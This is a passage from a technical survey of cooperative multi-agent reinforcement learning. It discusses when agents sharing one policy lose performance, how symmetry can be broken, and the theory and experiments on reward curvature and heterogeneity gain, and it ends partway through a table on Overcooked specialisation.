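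The way the agents observe the grid makes the task harder for a shared policy. Each agent's input consists of its own position, its goal and its teammate's position, but the researchers processed these coordinates so that the view from one end of the bridge looks the same as the view from the other. With the raw coordinates, a shared policy could follow a rule such as "the agent that started on the left crosses first" without randomising. The −0.64 therefore reflects the loss from sharing a policy among agents whose inputs don't reveal their side, and doesn't apply to every version of Bridge.

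QMIX and QPLEX, which learn values instead of policies, did worse still, with −1.18 and −1.48. The main reason is not sharing but how they combine the agents' individual action values into a team value. Both methods require the best joint action to consist of each agent's individually best action. In XOR, if agent 1 values action 0 above action 1, the team value must rank (1, 0) below (0, 1), although both give a reward of 1. If both agents value their two actions equally, all four combinations get the same value. Fu and colleagues prove that no such method can represent the XOR rewards, whether or not the agents share networks. The methods could still learn to play one of the two solutions in the one-step game, but not in Bridge.

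### Acting in turn, or drawing lots

If agents act in sequence, even identical ones can solve XOR every time. In an auto-regressive policy, each agent sees the actions that earlier agents have just chosen. For agents acting in the order $1, \dots, n$,

$$\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{o}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta\left(a_i \mid o_i, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}\right)$$

In the XOR game, the first agent picks one of the two actions at random and the second picks the other. Both agents can use the same weights because the second receives the first agent's action as an extra input.

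The auto-regressive policy can also use every solution, whereas simultaneous, independent agents have to settle on one. Suppose that in the permutation game one agent randomised between two actions. Its teammates would have to avoid both, which leaves $n-2$ actions for $n-1$ agents, so some agents would sometimes clash. Optimal independent agents must therefore be deterministic. Fu and colleagues confirmed this with four agents, for whom 24 of the 256 joint actions succeed. Their auto-regressive policy learned to use all 24, while separate policies always settled on one. In Bridge, the auto-regressive policy learned to let either agent cross first, but only with an extra training objective that also rewards the choices of the agents early in the order. Without that objective, it nearly always made the same choice.

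This requires communication, because each agent has to wait for the earlier ones and receive their actions within the same time step. Execution is therefore no longer decentralised. The agents also need an order in which to act. Patil and colleagues point out that for truly identical agents, agreeing on an order is the same problem as XOR. A fixed order supplied from outside works as an agent ID.

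An alternative is to have agents draw lots, as in the network Diamond Attention. At every step, each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 that all the agents can see, and it ignores teammates with lower numbers. The agent with the highest number considers only the task, and the one with the lowest takes every teammate into account. Given the numbers, the agents can act deterministically, and the network solved XOR every time with both two and three agents, even when they took their most probable actions.

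Patil and colleagues also calculate how much randomness the agents need. If each of $n$ identical players broadcasts $k$ random bits, they can take different actions whenever all their strings differ. Two players' strings differ with probability $1 - 2^{-k}$, which is ½ for one bit and 0.999 for ten. The proof assumes that players with equal strings always clash, but they could still toss private coins, which would raise the probability of success to $1 - 2^{-(k+1)}$. Either way, each extra bit halves the chance of failure, as each extra round did in the repeated game, but here the agents toss their coins before acting.

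Each agent needs its own random draw. A single random signal seen by all agents would not help a shared policy in XOR, because both agents would still have the same input and the ceiling of ½ would apply for every value of the signal. Such a signal does widen the choice of joint policies, as Wang and Lawry (2026) note in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*. It would also let two agents swap roles at random without clashing, but only if they were already specialists.

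Training can still fail when agents draw lots. With five agents and five actions, Diamond Attention failed to learn the permutation game even when Patil and colleagues reshaped the reward to help it. Agents choosing at random succeed less than 4% of the time in this setting, so they have few successes to learn from. A network trained with two agents on three actions also failed completely when a third agent joined.

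In many tasks, agents don't need to draw lots to act differently. In a foraging task where food reappears at random places, Patil and colleagues' network did about as well without the ranking, because the agents' observations already differed. They argue that the ranking does matter when conditions change after training, and support this with a simplified StarCraft battle. After training with five units, the network with the ranking won 49.7% of battles with eight units, and the version without it won none. But the ranking lowered the win rate on the original battle from 100% to 83%, and StarCraft units already differ in position and type, so it is unclear whether symmetry breaking explains the result.

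### When sharing provably loses nothing

Cooperative navigation, in which $N$ agents must cover $N$ landmarks, also needs every agent to do something different. Yet a shared policy can be optimal there. Chen and colleagues set out to explain why, by defining a class of tasks they call homogeneous Markov games. Such a game meets three conditions:

1. All agents have the same set of actions, and the state $s$ splits into one local state per agent, $(s_1, \dots, s_N)$, all from the same set.
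2. Reordering the agents leaves the game unchanged. If a permutation $M$ rearranges the local states and the actions in the same way, the transition probabilities stay the same and each agent's reward moves with it.
3. Each agent observes the whole state from its own point of view, without losing any information, and the points of view are interchangeable. If agents $i$ and $j$ swap places, $i$ now observes exactly what $j$ observed before.

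Cooperative navigation meets this condition. An agent's local state contains its position and velocity and the landmarks' positions. The agent observes its own position and velocity, and the relative positions of teammates and landmarks. If two agents swap places, they also swap observations.

Chen and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that in such games the best joint policy in which every agent uses the same function of its observation is as good as the best joint policy of any kind. In other words, sharing costs nothing. The proof runs as follows. Take a state $s$ and let $Ms$ be the same state with agents $i$ and $j$ swapped. By condition 2, there is supposedly an optimal joint policy under which $i$ does in $s$ what $j$ does in $Ms$:

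$$\pi_i(\cdot \mid s) = \pi_j(\cdot \mid Ms)$$

By condition 3, agent $i$ observes the same thing in $s$ as agent $j$ does in $Ms$, so the two agents respond to that observation in the same way. This holds for every state and every pair of agents, so all the agents can share one policy.

Now try it on XOR. Give both agents a local state that is always 0, so that the only state is (0, 0).

- Condition 1 holds, since both agents have the same actions and the same local state.
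- Condition 2 holds, since swapping the two actions doesn't change whether they differ.
- Condition 3 holds trivially, since there is one state and both agents see it.

So XOR is a homogeneous Markov game. According to the theorem, a shared policy should earn 1, but it earns at most ½.

The mistaken step assumes that an optimal policy with $\pi_i(\cdot \mid s) = \pi_j(\cdot \mid Ms)$ exists. In XOR, swapping the agents leaves the state unchanged, so $Ms = s$ and the equation becomes $\pi_1(\cdot \mid s) = \pi_2(\cdot \mid s)$, which every optimal joint policy violates. The game's symmetry guarantees only that swapping the agents' policies turns one optimum into another, here (0, 1) into (1, 0), not that some optimum stays the same under the swap.

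The theorem therefore needs the condition that, in every state, some optimal joint action gives the same action to agents with the same local state. To prove the theorem under this condition, we group states that differ only in the order of the agents, pick one state from each group, and choose such a joint action for it. We then copy that joint action to the other states in the group, moving each agent's action along with its local state. The copies are consistent because agents that can swap places without changing the state have the same action.

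The simplest way to satisfy the proviso is to ensure that no two agents ever have the same local state. Cooperative navigation does this when agents start at random points in a plane, since the chance that two of them coincide exactly is zero. Agents that nearly coincide are still a problem in practice, because a neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. The proviso also holds in tasks where agents with the same local state should do the same thing, such as pushing together. Chen and colleagues illustrate their proof with three agents on the left, in the middle and on the right, so their example doesn't show the problem with ties.

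Chen and colleagues' counterexample doesn't reveal it either. They present Kuba's game as a task outside the class, saying it fails condition 3. In an appendix, they bring it into the class by giving each agent a unique local state, a number that falls from 1 for the first agent to −1 for the last. This number is effectively an agent ID, and it works for the same reason any ID does. With it, linear policies learned the task for teams of 10 and 50 agents, although they were trained with a reward that gives partial credit instead of the original all-or-nothing one.

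The conditions also explain Bridge. The two agents start at opposite ends, so their local states differ, and a shared policy that saw the raw positions could be optimal. Mirroring the observations violates condition 3, because an agent can no longer tell from its observation which of two mirror-image states the team is in.

Wang and Lawry's framework, published in October 2026, separates two ideas that are conflated in the proof. They say two agents have the same structural type if some relabelling of the game maps one to the other and preserves the value of every joint policy, once the policy is relabelled to match. This is a property of the game, and a particular joint policy may still change under the relabelling. The two XOR agents have the same structural type, but no optimal policy treats them alike. Showing that agents are interchangeable is therefore not enough to justify sharing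 a policy among them.

### Where training a shared policy can end up

Even where sharing hurts performance, a well-trained shared policy is stable in a surprising way. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile. One group of passengers needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis take different groups and 1 if both choose the same group.

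If each taxi independently goes to work with probability $p$, the team earns $1 + 2p(1-p)$ on average. This is highest, at 1.5, when $p = 1/2$ and each taxi is tossing a coin. If Auto keeps tossing a coin and the engineers retrain only Mobile, the team still earns 1.5 on average, because Mobile has an even chance of matching Auto whatever it does. Neither taxi can improve the result on its own, so both taxis tossing a coin is a Nash equilibrium.

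Emmons and colleagues prove that if all players always receive the same payoff, any strategy that is a local optimum among symmetric strategies is also a Nash equilibrium. Suppose one of $n$ interchangeable players could gain by switching to some action $a$. If all the players instead shift a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ towards $a$, exactly one of them switches with probability roughly $n\varepsilon$, and two or more switch with probability of the order of $\varepsilon^2$. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the gain from single switches outweighs any harm from simultaneous ones. A small step would therefore improve the symmetric strategy, so it was not a local optimum.

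Once a shared policy has been trained to such an optimum, fine-tuning one agent's copy therefore can't improve the team, and at least two copies have to change. The theorem assumes that agents can shift a little probability onto any single action, which Gaussian policies can't do. Emmons and colleagues also show that it holds approximately for policies that are only close to a local optimum.

The converse is false. In another version of the taxi game, each group is so large that it needs both taxis, and the team earns 1 if the taxis go the same way and 0 otherwise. Having each taxi toss a coin to choose its direction is again a Nash equilibrium, but it is now the worst symmetric strategy.

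Equilibria that use randomness are also fragile when agents change together. In the original taxi game, if Auto goes to work with probability 0.6 and Mobile with probability 0.4, they choose differently 52% of the time and the team earns 1.52. Once Auto leans towards work, Mobile strictly prefers home, and each further step in these directions increases the gain from the next. Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in certain games with tied payoffs, a local optimum among symmetric strategies is also a local optimum among all strategies if and only if it is deterministic. This instability is a risk for a team with a randomising shared policy, but it also means the agents can specialise if they get their own copies of the policy and continue training.

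To find out how common such cases are, Emmons and colleagues generated games with two to five players and two to five actions, 100 for each combination. When the payoffs were random, the best symmetric strategy they found used randomness, and was therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of the games, depending on the size. When the highest payoffs always went to players choosing the same action, the best symmetric strategy they found never used randomness. The percentages don't carry over to real tasks, whose payoffs aren't random, but they show that the taxi game is not an isolated case.

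Deterministic optima have the opposite problem, in that a team may never leave them. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, ten robots each choose action $a$, $b$ or $c$. If all choose $a$, the team earns 1. If exactly one chooses $b$ and the other nine choose $c$, it earns more, $1 + \epsilon$. Anything else earns nothing. Robots sharing a policy could try the better plan by each choosing $b$ with probability 1/10 and $c$ otherwise. They would succeed with probability $10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^9 = 0.39$, as in the last row of the earlier table, so they do better by all choosing $a$ unless $\epsilon$ is greater than about 1.58. Below that threshold, a team with a shared policy earns only $\epsilon$ less than a team of specialists, however many robots the better plan requires.

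Repeated play changes the calculation here as well. If each robot knows its own last action and the team's reward, the robots can keep trying until exactly one has chosen $b$ and then hold their actions. They fail about 1.6 times on average first. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the later gains make up for the lost rounds if the game lasts 18 rounds or more. But a shared policy that starts from "everyone plays $a$" and improves in small steps would be unlikely to find this strategy, because a robot that occasionally tries $b$ or $c$ spoils the round.

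## Which rewards favour different behaviour

In the XOR and permutation games, the team earns nothing unless its agents act differently. Many rewards don't require this, and some penalise it. Amir and colleagues work out which rewards favour different behaviour in tasks where a team divides its effort among several jobs. This depends on the reward's curvature, which roughly describes whether a job benefits more from one agent's full effort or from a little effort by everyone.

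### Effort, task scores and the team's reward

There are $N$ agents and $M$ tasks. Agent $i$ puts effort $r_{ij} \ge 0$ into task $j$, and its efforts add up to at most 1. "Effort" can stand for any contribution, such as how close an agent is to a goal or how many troops it sends to a battlefield. The efforts form a matrix $A$ with a row for each agent and a column $a_j$ for each task.

An inner function $T_j$ turns each column into a score for that task, and an outer function $U$ combines the scores into the team's reward:

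$$R(A) = U\big(T_1(a_1), \dots, T_M(a_M)\big)$$

Amir and colleagues assume that reordering the agents or the tasks doesn't change the reward and that extra effort never lowers it. Holding effort back therefore never helps, so we can assume each agent's efforts sum to exactly 1.

If the inner function is the maximum, a task needs only one committed agent, as when any member of a search party can find the missing object. If it is the minimum, the task needs every agent, and if it is the mean, only the total effort matters. The reward depends on the worst-served task when the outer function is the minimum, and on the best-served task when it is the maximum.

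A team behaves identically if all the rows of $A$ are the same. Let $R_{\text{hom}}$ be the best reward such a team can earn and $R_{\text{het}}$ the best reward when each agent may choose its own row. In these terms, the heterogeneity gain is

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{het}} - R_{\text{hom}}$$

It can't be negative, because a team that is free to behave differently can also choose to behave identically.

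In an example with two agents and two tasks, each agent divides one unit of effort between the tasks. Each task's score is the larger of the two agents' efforts on it, and the team's reward is the smaller of the two scores. If both agents put effort $c$ into task 1 and $1-c$ into task 2, the scores are $c$ and $1-c$, so the reward is at most ½. If each agent specialises in a different task, both scores are 1 and the reward is 1, which is ½ more than the best that identical agents can earn.

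If the inner function is the mean instead, specialists score ½ on each task and earn ½, but identical agents that split their effort evenly earn the same, so the gain is zero. If each agent must pick a single task, however, identical agents pick the same one, score 0 on the other and earn nothing. Specialists still earn ½, so the gain is ½ again. The gain can therefore depend on whether agents can divide their effort, even when the reward function stays the same.

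### Comparing concentrated and even effort

The general result uses majorisation, a way of comparing how unevenly two lists of numbers with the same total are spread. List $x$ majorises list $y$ if, for every $k$, the $k$ largest entries of $x$ add up to at least as much as the $k$ largest entries of $y$. For example, (1, 0) majorises (0.7, 0.3), which majorises (0.5, 0.5). The lists (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) aren't comparable, because the first has the larger top entry but its top two entries add up to 0.8, against 1 for the second. Every list majorises the perfectly even list with the same total, and the theorems rely on this fact.

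A function is Schur-convex if it never decreases when we replace a list with one that majorises it, and Schur-concave if it never increases. A Schur-convex function is strict if it increases whenever the two lists are not reorderings of each other. *Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal* (2026) describes most meaningful measures of inequity as Schur-convex and most measures of equity as Schur-concave.

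| Function | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.5) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Schur-convex |
| Sum of squares | 1 | 0.58 | 0.5 | Schur-convex |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both |
| Sum of square roots | 1 | 1.38 | 1.41 | Schur-concave |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Schur-concave |

A score of the form $\sum_i g(r_{ij})$ is Schur-convex if $g$ is convex, meaning that its graph bends upwards, and Schur-concave if $g$ is concave.

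### Three theorems about the gain

By Theorem 3.2, if every inner function is Schur-concave, then $\Delta R = 0$, so identical agents can match any team of specialists. Replacing each agent's row in any allocation with the average of all the rows makes the agents identical. Each task still receives the same total effort, now spread evenly across agents. Because the inner functions are Schur-concave, no task score falls, and neither does the reward.

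Theorem 3.1 covers the opposite case, in which every inner function is strictly Schur-convex and the outer function increases whenever any task score does. The gain is then positive unless every best allocation for identical agents puts all their effort into a single task.

The proof starts from the best identical allocation and redistributes effort among the agents while keeping each task's total fixed. Suppose three agents each split their effort evenly between two tasks, so each task receives 1.5. We assign one agent entirely to task 1 and another entirely to task 2, and let the third keep its even split. Each task still receives 1.5, but in contributions of 1, 0.5 and 0 instead of three contributions of 0.5. The new contributions majorise the old ones, so both scores rise, and so does the reward. The redistribution changes nothing only if all the agents were already putting all their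 effort into the same task.

A strictly Schur-convex inner function does not guarantee a gain from specialisation. Suppose two agents divide their effort between two tasks, the inner function scores each task by the sum of squared efforts, and the outer function adds the scores. Specialists earn 1 + 1 = 2, but two agents working on the same task also earn 2, so the gain is zero. If the outer function instead adds the square roots of the scores, specialists still earn 2, while identical agents earn $\sqrt{2}$ however they split their effort, so the gain is about 0.59. Amir and colleagues prove that the gain is always positive when the inner function sums a strictly convex function of each effort and the outer function sums a strictly concave, increasing function of each score, provided both summed functions are zero at zero.

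Theorem 3.3 applies when task scores are never negative, a task with no effort scores zero, and the scores always add up to the same constant $C$. The gain is then zero if the outer function is strictly Schur-convex, because the most uneven list of scores, $(C, 0, \dots, 0)$, gives the highest reward, and identical agents can produce it by all working on task 1.

With three or more tasks, the constant-total assumption forces each task's score to be proportional to the total effort on that task. Suppose that the agents put efforts $a$ into task 1, $b$ into task 2 and the rest into task 3. Moving $b$ to task 1 must leave the total at $C$, so $T_1(a) + T_2(b) = T_1(a+b)$, and the only non-decreasing, symmetric functions that satisfy this equation are multiples of total effort. These are Schur-concave, so Theorem 3.2 already gives a zero gain when effort is divisible. Theorem 3.3 is more useful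 when each agent must choose one task, because the averaging behind Theorem 3.2 is then impossible but all the agents can still choose task 1.

### The gains for minimum, mean and maximum

None of the theorems settles the case of an inner maximum and an outer minimum, since raising one score doesn't raise the minimum if another score is lower. Amir and colleagues therefore worked out each combination of minimum, mean and maximum separately. The table gives the gain when there are at least as many agents as tasks.

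| Outer function | Effort | Inner minimum | Inner mean | Inner maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Divisible | 0 | 0 | $(M-1)/M$ |
| Minimum | One task each | 0 | $\lfloor N/M \rfloor / N$ | 1 |
| Mean | Divisible | 0 | 0 | $(M-1)/M$ |
| Mean | One task each | 0 | 0 | $(M-1)/M$ |
| Maximum | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The published table lists the gain for divisible effort as $(M-1)/M$ without requiring $N \ge M$, but the formula fails when there are fewer agents than tasks. With two agents, three tasks and an outer minimum, one agent has to split its effort between two tasks, so specialists earn 1/2. Identical agents earn 1/3, so the gain is 1/6 instead of the 2/3 that the formula gives.

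The one non-zero entry in the "inner mean" column shows how much it matters whether agents can divide their effort between tasks. With eleven agents and two tasks, specialists can put five agents on one task and six on the other, so the lower score is 5/11. Identical agents that must each choose one task all choose the same one and leave the other empty. The reward has the same curvature as when effort is divisible, but identical agents can no longer achieve an even split by each dividing their effort equally.

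*The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (Artis, Akarca and Achterberg, 2026) presents a parallel theory that reaches a much stronger conclusion, partly because of a similar restriction. Under this theory, any distributed production system that optimises its performance becomes more heterogeneous, up to a limit set by the demands on it. In the simplest version of the model, the system's output is a weighted sum of its agents' outputs, so the reward has no curvature that would favour specialists. Specialists have an advantage because each agent's abilities are limited, with skills that follow a bell curve around one speciality. If demand has two separate peaks, identical agents can't match it, because their combined output has only one.

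Amir and colleagues also apply their analysis to two well-known games. In a team version of Colonel Blotto, several colonels divide their troops among battlefields, and the team wins a field if its combined force there is larger than the opponent's. Only the total matters, so the team gains nothing when its colonels specialise. Two colonels sending 50 soldiers each do as well as one sending 100. Specialising would help if soldiers from different armies fought less effectively side by side.

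In level-based foraging, agents collect food by standing on it, and an item's level is the number of agents needed to collect it. Suppose four agents face three level-2 items, each worth 2 points. Agents that behave differently can form two pairs and earn 4 points in one step, while identical agents all go to the same item and earn 2.

### What identical behaviour means when agents can toss coins

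The definition of an identical team ignores the fact that agents with a shared policy can sample different actions from the same probabilities. The two-agent game with an inner maximum, an outer minimum and one task per agent is the XOR game. The table gives a gain of 1 for this game, but a shared policy that picks each task with probability ½ earns ½ on average, so its actual disadvantage is ½.

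When four agents each choose one of four tasks, and the reward takes the maximum over agents and then the mean over tasks, the reward is the share of tasks that at least one agent chooses. Agents that choose different tasks cover all four, while agents that make the same fixed choice cover only one, so the gain from different behaviour is 0.75. If agents with the same policy choose at random, they cover $1 - (3/4)^4 = 68\%$ of the tasks on average, and the gain falls to 0.32. The published gains for settings where each agent chooses one task are therefore upper limits when the shared policy samples its actions.

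### Testing the predictions

Amir and colleagues first trained agents on the one-step games, in which four agents faced four tasks and had nothing to observe. They compared separate policies with a shared policy after 12 million training steps, in nine runs. They then used the same nine rewards in two multi-step games, with 30 million steps and nine runs each.

In Multi-goal-capture, the task with two agents and two goals described earlier, an agent's effort on a goal is its relative closeness to that goal. In Tag, two learning agents chase two escapees among random obstacles. A fixed program controls the escapees. A chaser's effort on an escapee is 1 if it has caught that escapee and 0 otherwise. The team receives a reward at every step, so gains in Tag can exceed 1.

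The table shows the average measured gain and its standard deviation across runs. For the matrix games, the predicted gain is in brackets.

| Outer, inner | Matrix game, divisible effort | Matrix game, one task each | Multi-goal-capture | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min, max | 0.690 ± 0.026 (0.75) | 1.0 (1) | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 3.47 ± 0.23 |
| Mean, max | 0.722 ± 0.002 (0.75) | 0.75 (0.75) | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.36 ± 1.44 |
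| Min, mean | 0.000 ± 0.001 (0) | 0.25 (0.25) | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 1.68 ± 0.24 |
| Max, min | −0.037 ± 0.023 (0) | 0.0 (0) | −0.08 ± 0.06 | −0.02 ± 0.09 |
| Max, mean | −0.009 ± 0.005 (0) | 0.0 (0) | −0.07 ± 0.08 | −0.11 ± 0.18 |
| Max, max | 0.029 ± 0.006 (0) | 0.0 (0) | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −0.30 ± 0.15 |

For the three remaining rewards, the theory predicts no gain, and every measured average was within 0.03 of zero.

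The results in the matrix games match the theory exactly when each agent chooses one task, and closely when agents can divide their effort. But the gain of exactly 1 in the permutation game is a little suspicious. Four agents sharing a policy can earn 0.094 in that game, so the gain should be about 0.91. Presumably the researchers tested each agent's most probable action, so the shared policy earned nothing.

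In Multi-goal-capture, the gain was positive only for the two rewards with an inner maximum and an outer minimum or mean, as predicted for divisible effort. The gain was larger with the outer minimum, although the one-step theory gives ½ for both. Amir and colleagues attribute this to how easily a shared policy learns. With an outer mean, two agents that stay together earn ½ wherever they are, so the shared policy has many good solutions. With an outer minimum, they earn ½ only exactly at the midpoint between the goals, and any error lowers their reward. Under the outer minimum, agents with separate policies swung apart instead of heading straight for their goals, because the reward is higher when an agent is far from the other goal as well as close to its own.

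Effort in Tag is all or nothing, so the theory predicts a gain for a third reward, the outer minimum with an inner mean. The measured gain was 1.68, about half the 3.47 for the inner maximum, which matches the one-half ratio in the one-step theory. The third positive result, a gain of 0.36 for an outer mean with an inner maximum, is much weaker. Amir and colleagues count it as a success, but the standard deviation is four times the average, so it can't be distinguished from zero with nine runs.

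#### Why some measured gains are negative

The gain cannot be negative by definition, so the negative values must come from training. With an outer maximum and an inner minimum, the team earns the most when all agents go to the same goal. A shared policy tends to send them to the same goal, while separate policies have to learn to pick the same one and were still behind when training ended. Amir and colleagues expect more training to close the gap.

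The problem gets worse with more agents. In the matrix game with eight agents and eight tasks, the same reward gave an average gain of −0.75 when each agent had to choose one task. The team earns 1 only if all eight choose the same task, which happens about once in two million attempts when agents choose at random. If a shared policy's preferences drift, all eight agents move towards the same task, whereas eight separate policies can drift in different directions. Amir and colleagues found that longer training brought the negative gains in the matrix games back to zero.

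Another experiment used Tag with eight chasers and three escapees. The average gain was positive for the two rewards predicted to produce one (1.24 and 0.11) and negative for the three control rewards, the lowest being −3.71. That loss is about three times the largest gain. In a team of this size, the difficulty of learning separate policies can matter more than the reward's curvature.

#### Football, where only part of the reward fits the theory

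In a football drill, two learning agents try to score against a defender controlled by a fixed program. The team is rewarded partly for moving the ball towards the goal and keeping the defender away from it. Amir and colleagues added a second part to the reward, structured as in their theory, in which the two tasks are tackling the ball and tackling the opponent.

Separate policies beat a shared one by 1.76 ± 0.72 when the inner function was the maximum and the outer function was the minimum, and by 1.18 ± 0.11 when the outer function was the mean instead. The gain was 0.01 ± 0.07 when both functions were the mean and −0.08 ± 0.73 when both were the minimum. These last two rewards are useful controls because football might have favoured different roles whatever the extra reward was. There were only six runs per reward, and the minimum–minimum result varied too much to rule out a moderate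 gain or loss.

### Searching for rewards that favour specialists

For environments too complicated to analyse, Amir and colleagues propose Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search, or HetGPS. The method treats the environment as something to train. It needs a differentiable simulator, one that can calculate how a small change in the environment's settings $\theta$ would change the agents' total reward $G^\theta$. Each round has four steps:

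1. Run a team with separate policies and a team with a shared policy in the current environment.
2. Subtract the shared team's total reward from the other team's to get the measured gain.
3. Change the settings slightly in the direction that raises the gain: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta \big(G^\theta(\pi_{\text{het}}) - G^\theta(\pi_{\text{hom}})\big)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
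4. Train both teams further with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The method can update the environment less often than the agents, or alternate between long phases of updating each. If the sign in step 3 is reversed, the method searches for environments where a shared policy does as well as separate ones.

In an experiment on Multi-goal-capture, HetGPS adjusted two settings that control the curvature of the inner and outer functions. Both functions were softmax averages, which weight each number $x$ by $e^{tx}$, where $t$ is the setting for that function. At $t = 0$ this is the ordinary mean. As $t$ rises it approaches the maximum, and as $t$ falls it approaches the minimum. Starting from the mean for both, HetGPS raised $t$ for the inner function and lowered it for the outer one, in effect recovering the inner maximum and outer minimum. The experiment used 13 runs of 90 million steps.

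The final values of $t$ varied widely between runs because the reward hardly changes once $t$ is large. Amir and colleagues prove that with two agents, two tasks and an outer setting of zero or less, the gain is at least $e^t/(e^t+1) - ½$. This bound is 0.38 for $t = 2$ and 0.49 for $t = 5$, which is close to its limit of ½, so raising $t$ further adds little.

HetGPS found the same pattern when the functions were sums of powers, $\sum_i x_i^t$, with $t$ between 0.3 and 6. It also recovered from a bad start in a test with only three runs. The test began with $t = -5$ inside and $t = 5$ outside, the opposite of the theoretical recommendation, and after 50 million steps the values were about 13 inside and −10 outside.

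These results show that the search works, but they are a limited test of whether it can discover anything, because it had only two settings to adjust and the theory had already identified the best direction for both. The search isn't guaranteed to converge and could oscillate in some environments. A version for non-differentiable simulators remains untested.

*Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Jerath, 2026) instead adjusts the team to suit the task. Its method, ADiCo, gives each agent's policy a shared part and an individual part, and scales the individual part to reach a target level of System Neural Diversity, the measure of policy differences described earlier. During training, ADiCo nudges the target up and down and moves it in whichever direction improves the reward.

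With three agents, ADiCo settled at near zero diversity when there was one goal, about 0.8 when there were two, and 1.2 to 1.3 when there were three. The two-goal value is about two thirds of the three-goal value, as expected, because with two goals only two of the three pairs of agents have different goals.

In another task, three agents balanced a package on a platform, and low diversity worked best. When Patel and Jerath left diversity uncontrolled, it grew while the reward fell, and performance collapsed with the heaviest package. They don't test the curvature theory, but the balancing result is further evidence that letting agents differ more freely can make training worse. Their search for the best level of diversity can stop at a local optimum.

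### Equal effort is not equal weights

In the theory, "homogeneous" means that all agents divide their effort among the tasks in the same way, whatever their networks look like. A positive heterogeneity gain is therefore a reason to let agents behave differently, but not necessarily to give them separate networks, since richer observations or an agent ID may be enough.

The theory also doesn't require any agent to keep the same job. The matrix $A$ describes one moment, and two agents could swap rows at the next step without changing the reward. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most training methods tie each behaviour to a particular agent. It proposes that events should trigger behaviours instead, and measures behavioural diversity regardless of which agent carries out each behaviour.

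Requiring agents to be interchangeable excludes teams whose members have different abilities, where specialists often have an obvious advantage. Some tasks, such as several robots handling one object, may not split into separate efforts.

The largest open question is when the environment's dynamics, the rules for how actions change the state, are enough on their own to make different behaviour worthwhile. The theory can handle a reward at every step, but it assumes that agents can choose their efforts freely each time. Real agents have to move, and they get in each other's way. In the corridor task, for example, the robots' goals don't favour different roles, but the robots need different roles to get past each other. Amir and colleagues have no general rule for when this happens.

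## Tasks where generalists keep up with specialists

Amir and colleagues' theory assumes that agents can divide their effort freely, so it doesn't cover two cooks who need the same pot or meet in the same doorway. Mieczkowski and colleagues consider such obstacles, and claim that the value of specialists depends on how parallelisable a task is, meaning how much of it several agents can do at once. If two generalists can each do the whole job without getting in each other's way, they finish almost twice as much as one, so roles add little. If they would have to queue, they should split the job into complementary parts.

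### Amdahl's law in a kitchen

The argument comes from computer engineering. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from adding processors when only part of a program can run in parallel. If that part makes up a fraction $f$ of the work and runs $s$ times faster, the whole program speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

The serial part sets a ceiling. If half the work is serial, even an unlimited number of processors can only double the speed.

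Mieczkowski and colleagues adapt the law to Overcooked, a game in which two cooks on a small grid try to deliver as many soups as possible. For a one-onion soup, someone has to carry an onion to the pot, let it cook, bring a bowl and take the soup to the serving counter. Each step $i$ takes a share $f(i)$ of the total time, based on walking distance, with cooking counted as 10 time steps. It also has a capacity $\mathcal{B}_i$, the number of cooks who can do it at once. Adding an $N$th cook speeds up step $i$ by a factor $s_i$ and the whole task by $S$:

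$$s_i = \frac{\min(N, \mathcal{B}_i)}{\min(N-1, \mathcal{B}_i)}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{\sum_i f(i)/s_i}$$

Suppose each of the three walks takes 5 time steps, so that cooking takes 10 of the 25 time steps, or 40%. With one pot, a second cook can't speed up the cooking, so $s_i = \min(2,1)/\min(1,1) = 1$. For the walks $s_i = 2$, which gives $S = 1/(0.4 + 0.6/2) \approx 1.43$. With two pots, $s_i = 2$ for every step, so $S = 2$.

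The formula doesn't include the speed of specialists, so a low $S$ shows only that a second generalist adds little. It also treats the steps as a strict sequence, in which nobody fetches a bowl while the soup cooks. With perfect overlap, two cooks could do their 15 steps of walking while the single pot was busy and deliver a soup every 10 time steps, 2.5 times the speed of a lone cook who waits for the pot. The formula doesn't show whether generalists or specialists would come closer to that speed.

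The third weakness is that a narrow passage would never lower the predicted speed-up if the definition of the capacity $\mathcal{B}_i$ were taken literally. The capacity is the smaller of two scores, one for workstations and one for space. The spatial score counts how many shortest routes run along the same path, so it rises with congestion. Mieczkowski and colleagues mention a threshold of 0.8 above which an area counts as constrained, so presumably their code converted the score into a capacity, but they don't explain how.

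### What trained cooks did

The first experiment covered 3,200 kitchens, which combined 14 floor plans and five recipes with different numbers and positions of workstations. In each kitchen, the researchers trained two agents for 10 million steps with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. They repeated the training with five random seeds and kept the seed with the highest reward. They measured specialisation by Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is higher when the agents' actions overlap less.

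The correlation between predicted parallelisability and specialisation was −0.49. It was negative for all 14 floor plans and statistically significant for 11. The average JSD was 0.77 with one pot and 0.57 with two, and it rose from 0.61 in the least congested kitchens to 0.86 in the most congested. Extra bowls or serving counters made no significant difference, which makes sense if the cooks were waiting for the pot.

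The published shares of specialists and generalists need care, because the paper divides the same runs in two ways. One division has 74.9% specialists and 25.1% generalists. The other has 48.9% fully specialised, 22.3% fully generalist and 28.8% mixed. Subtracting one from the other gives four groups that don't overlap:

| JSD | Share of runs | First division | Second division |
|---|---|---|---|
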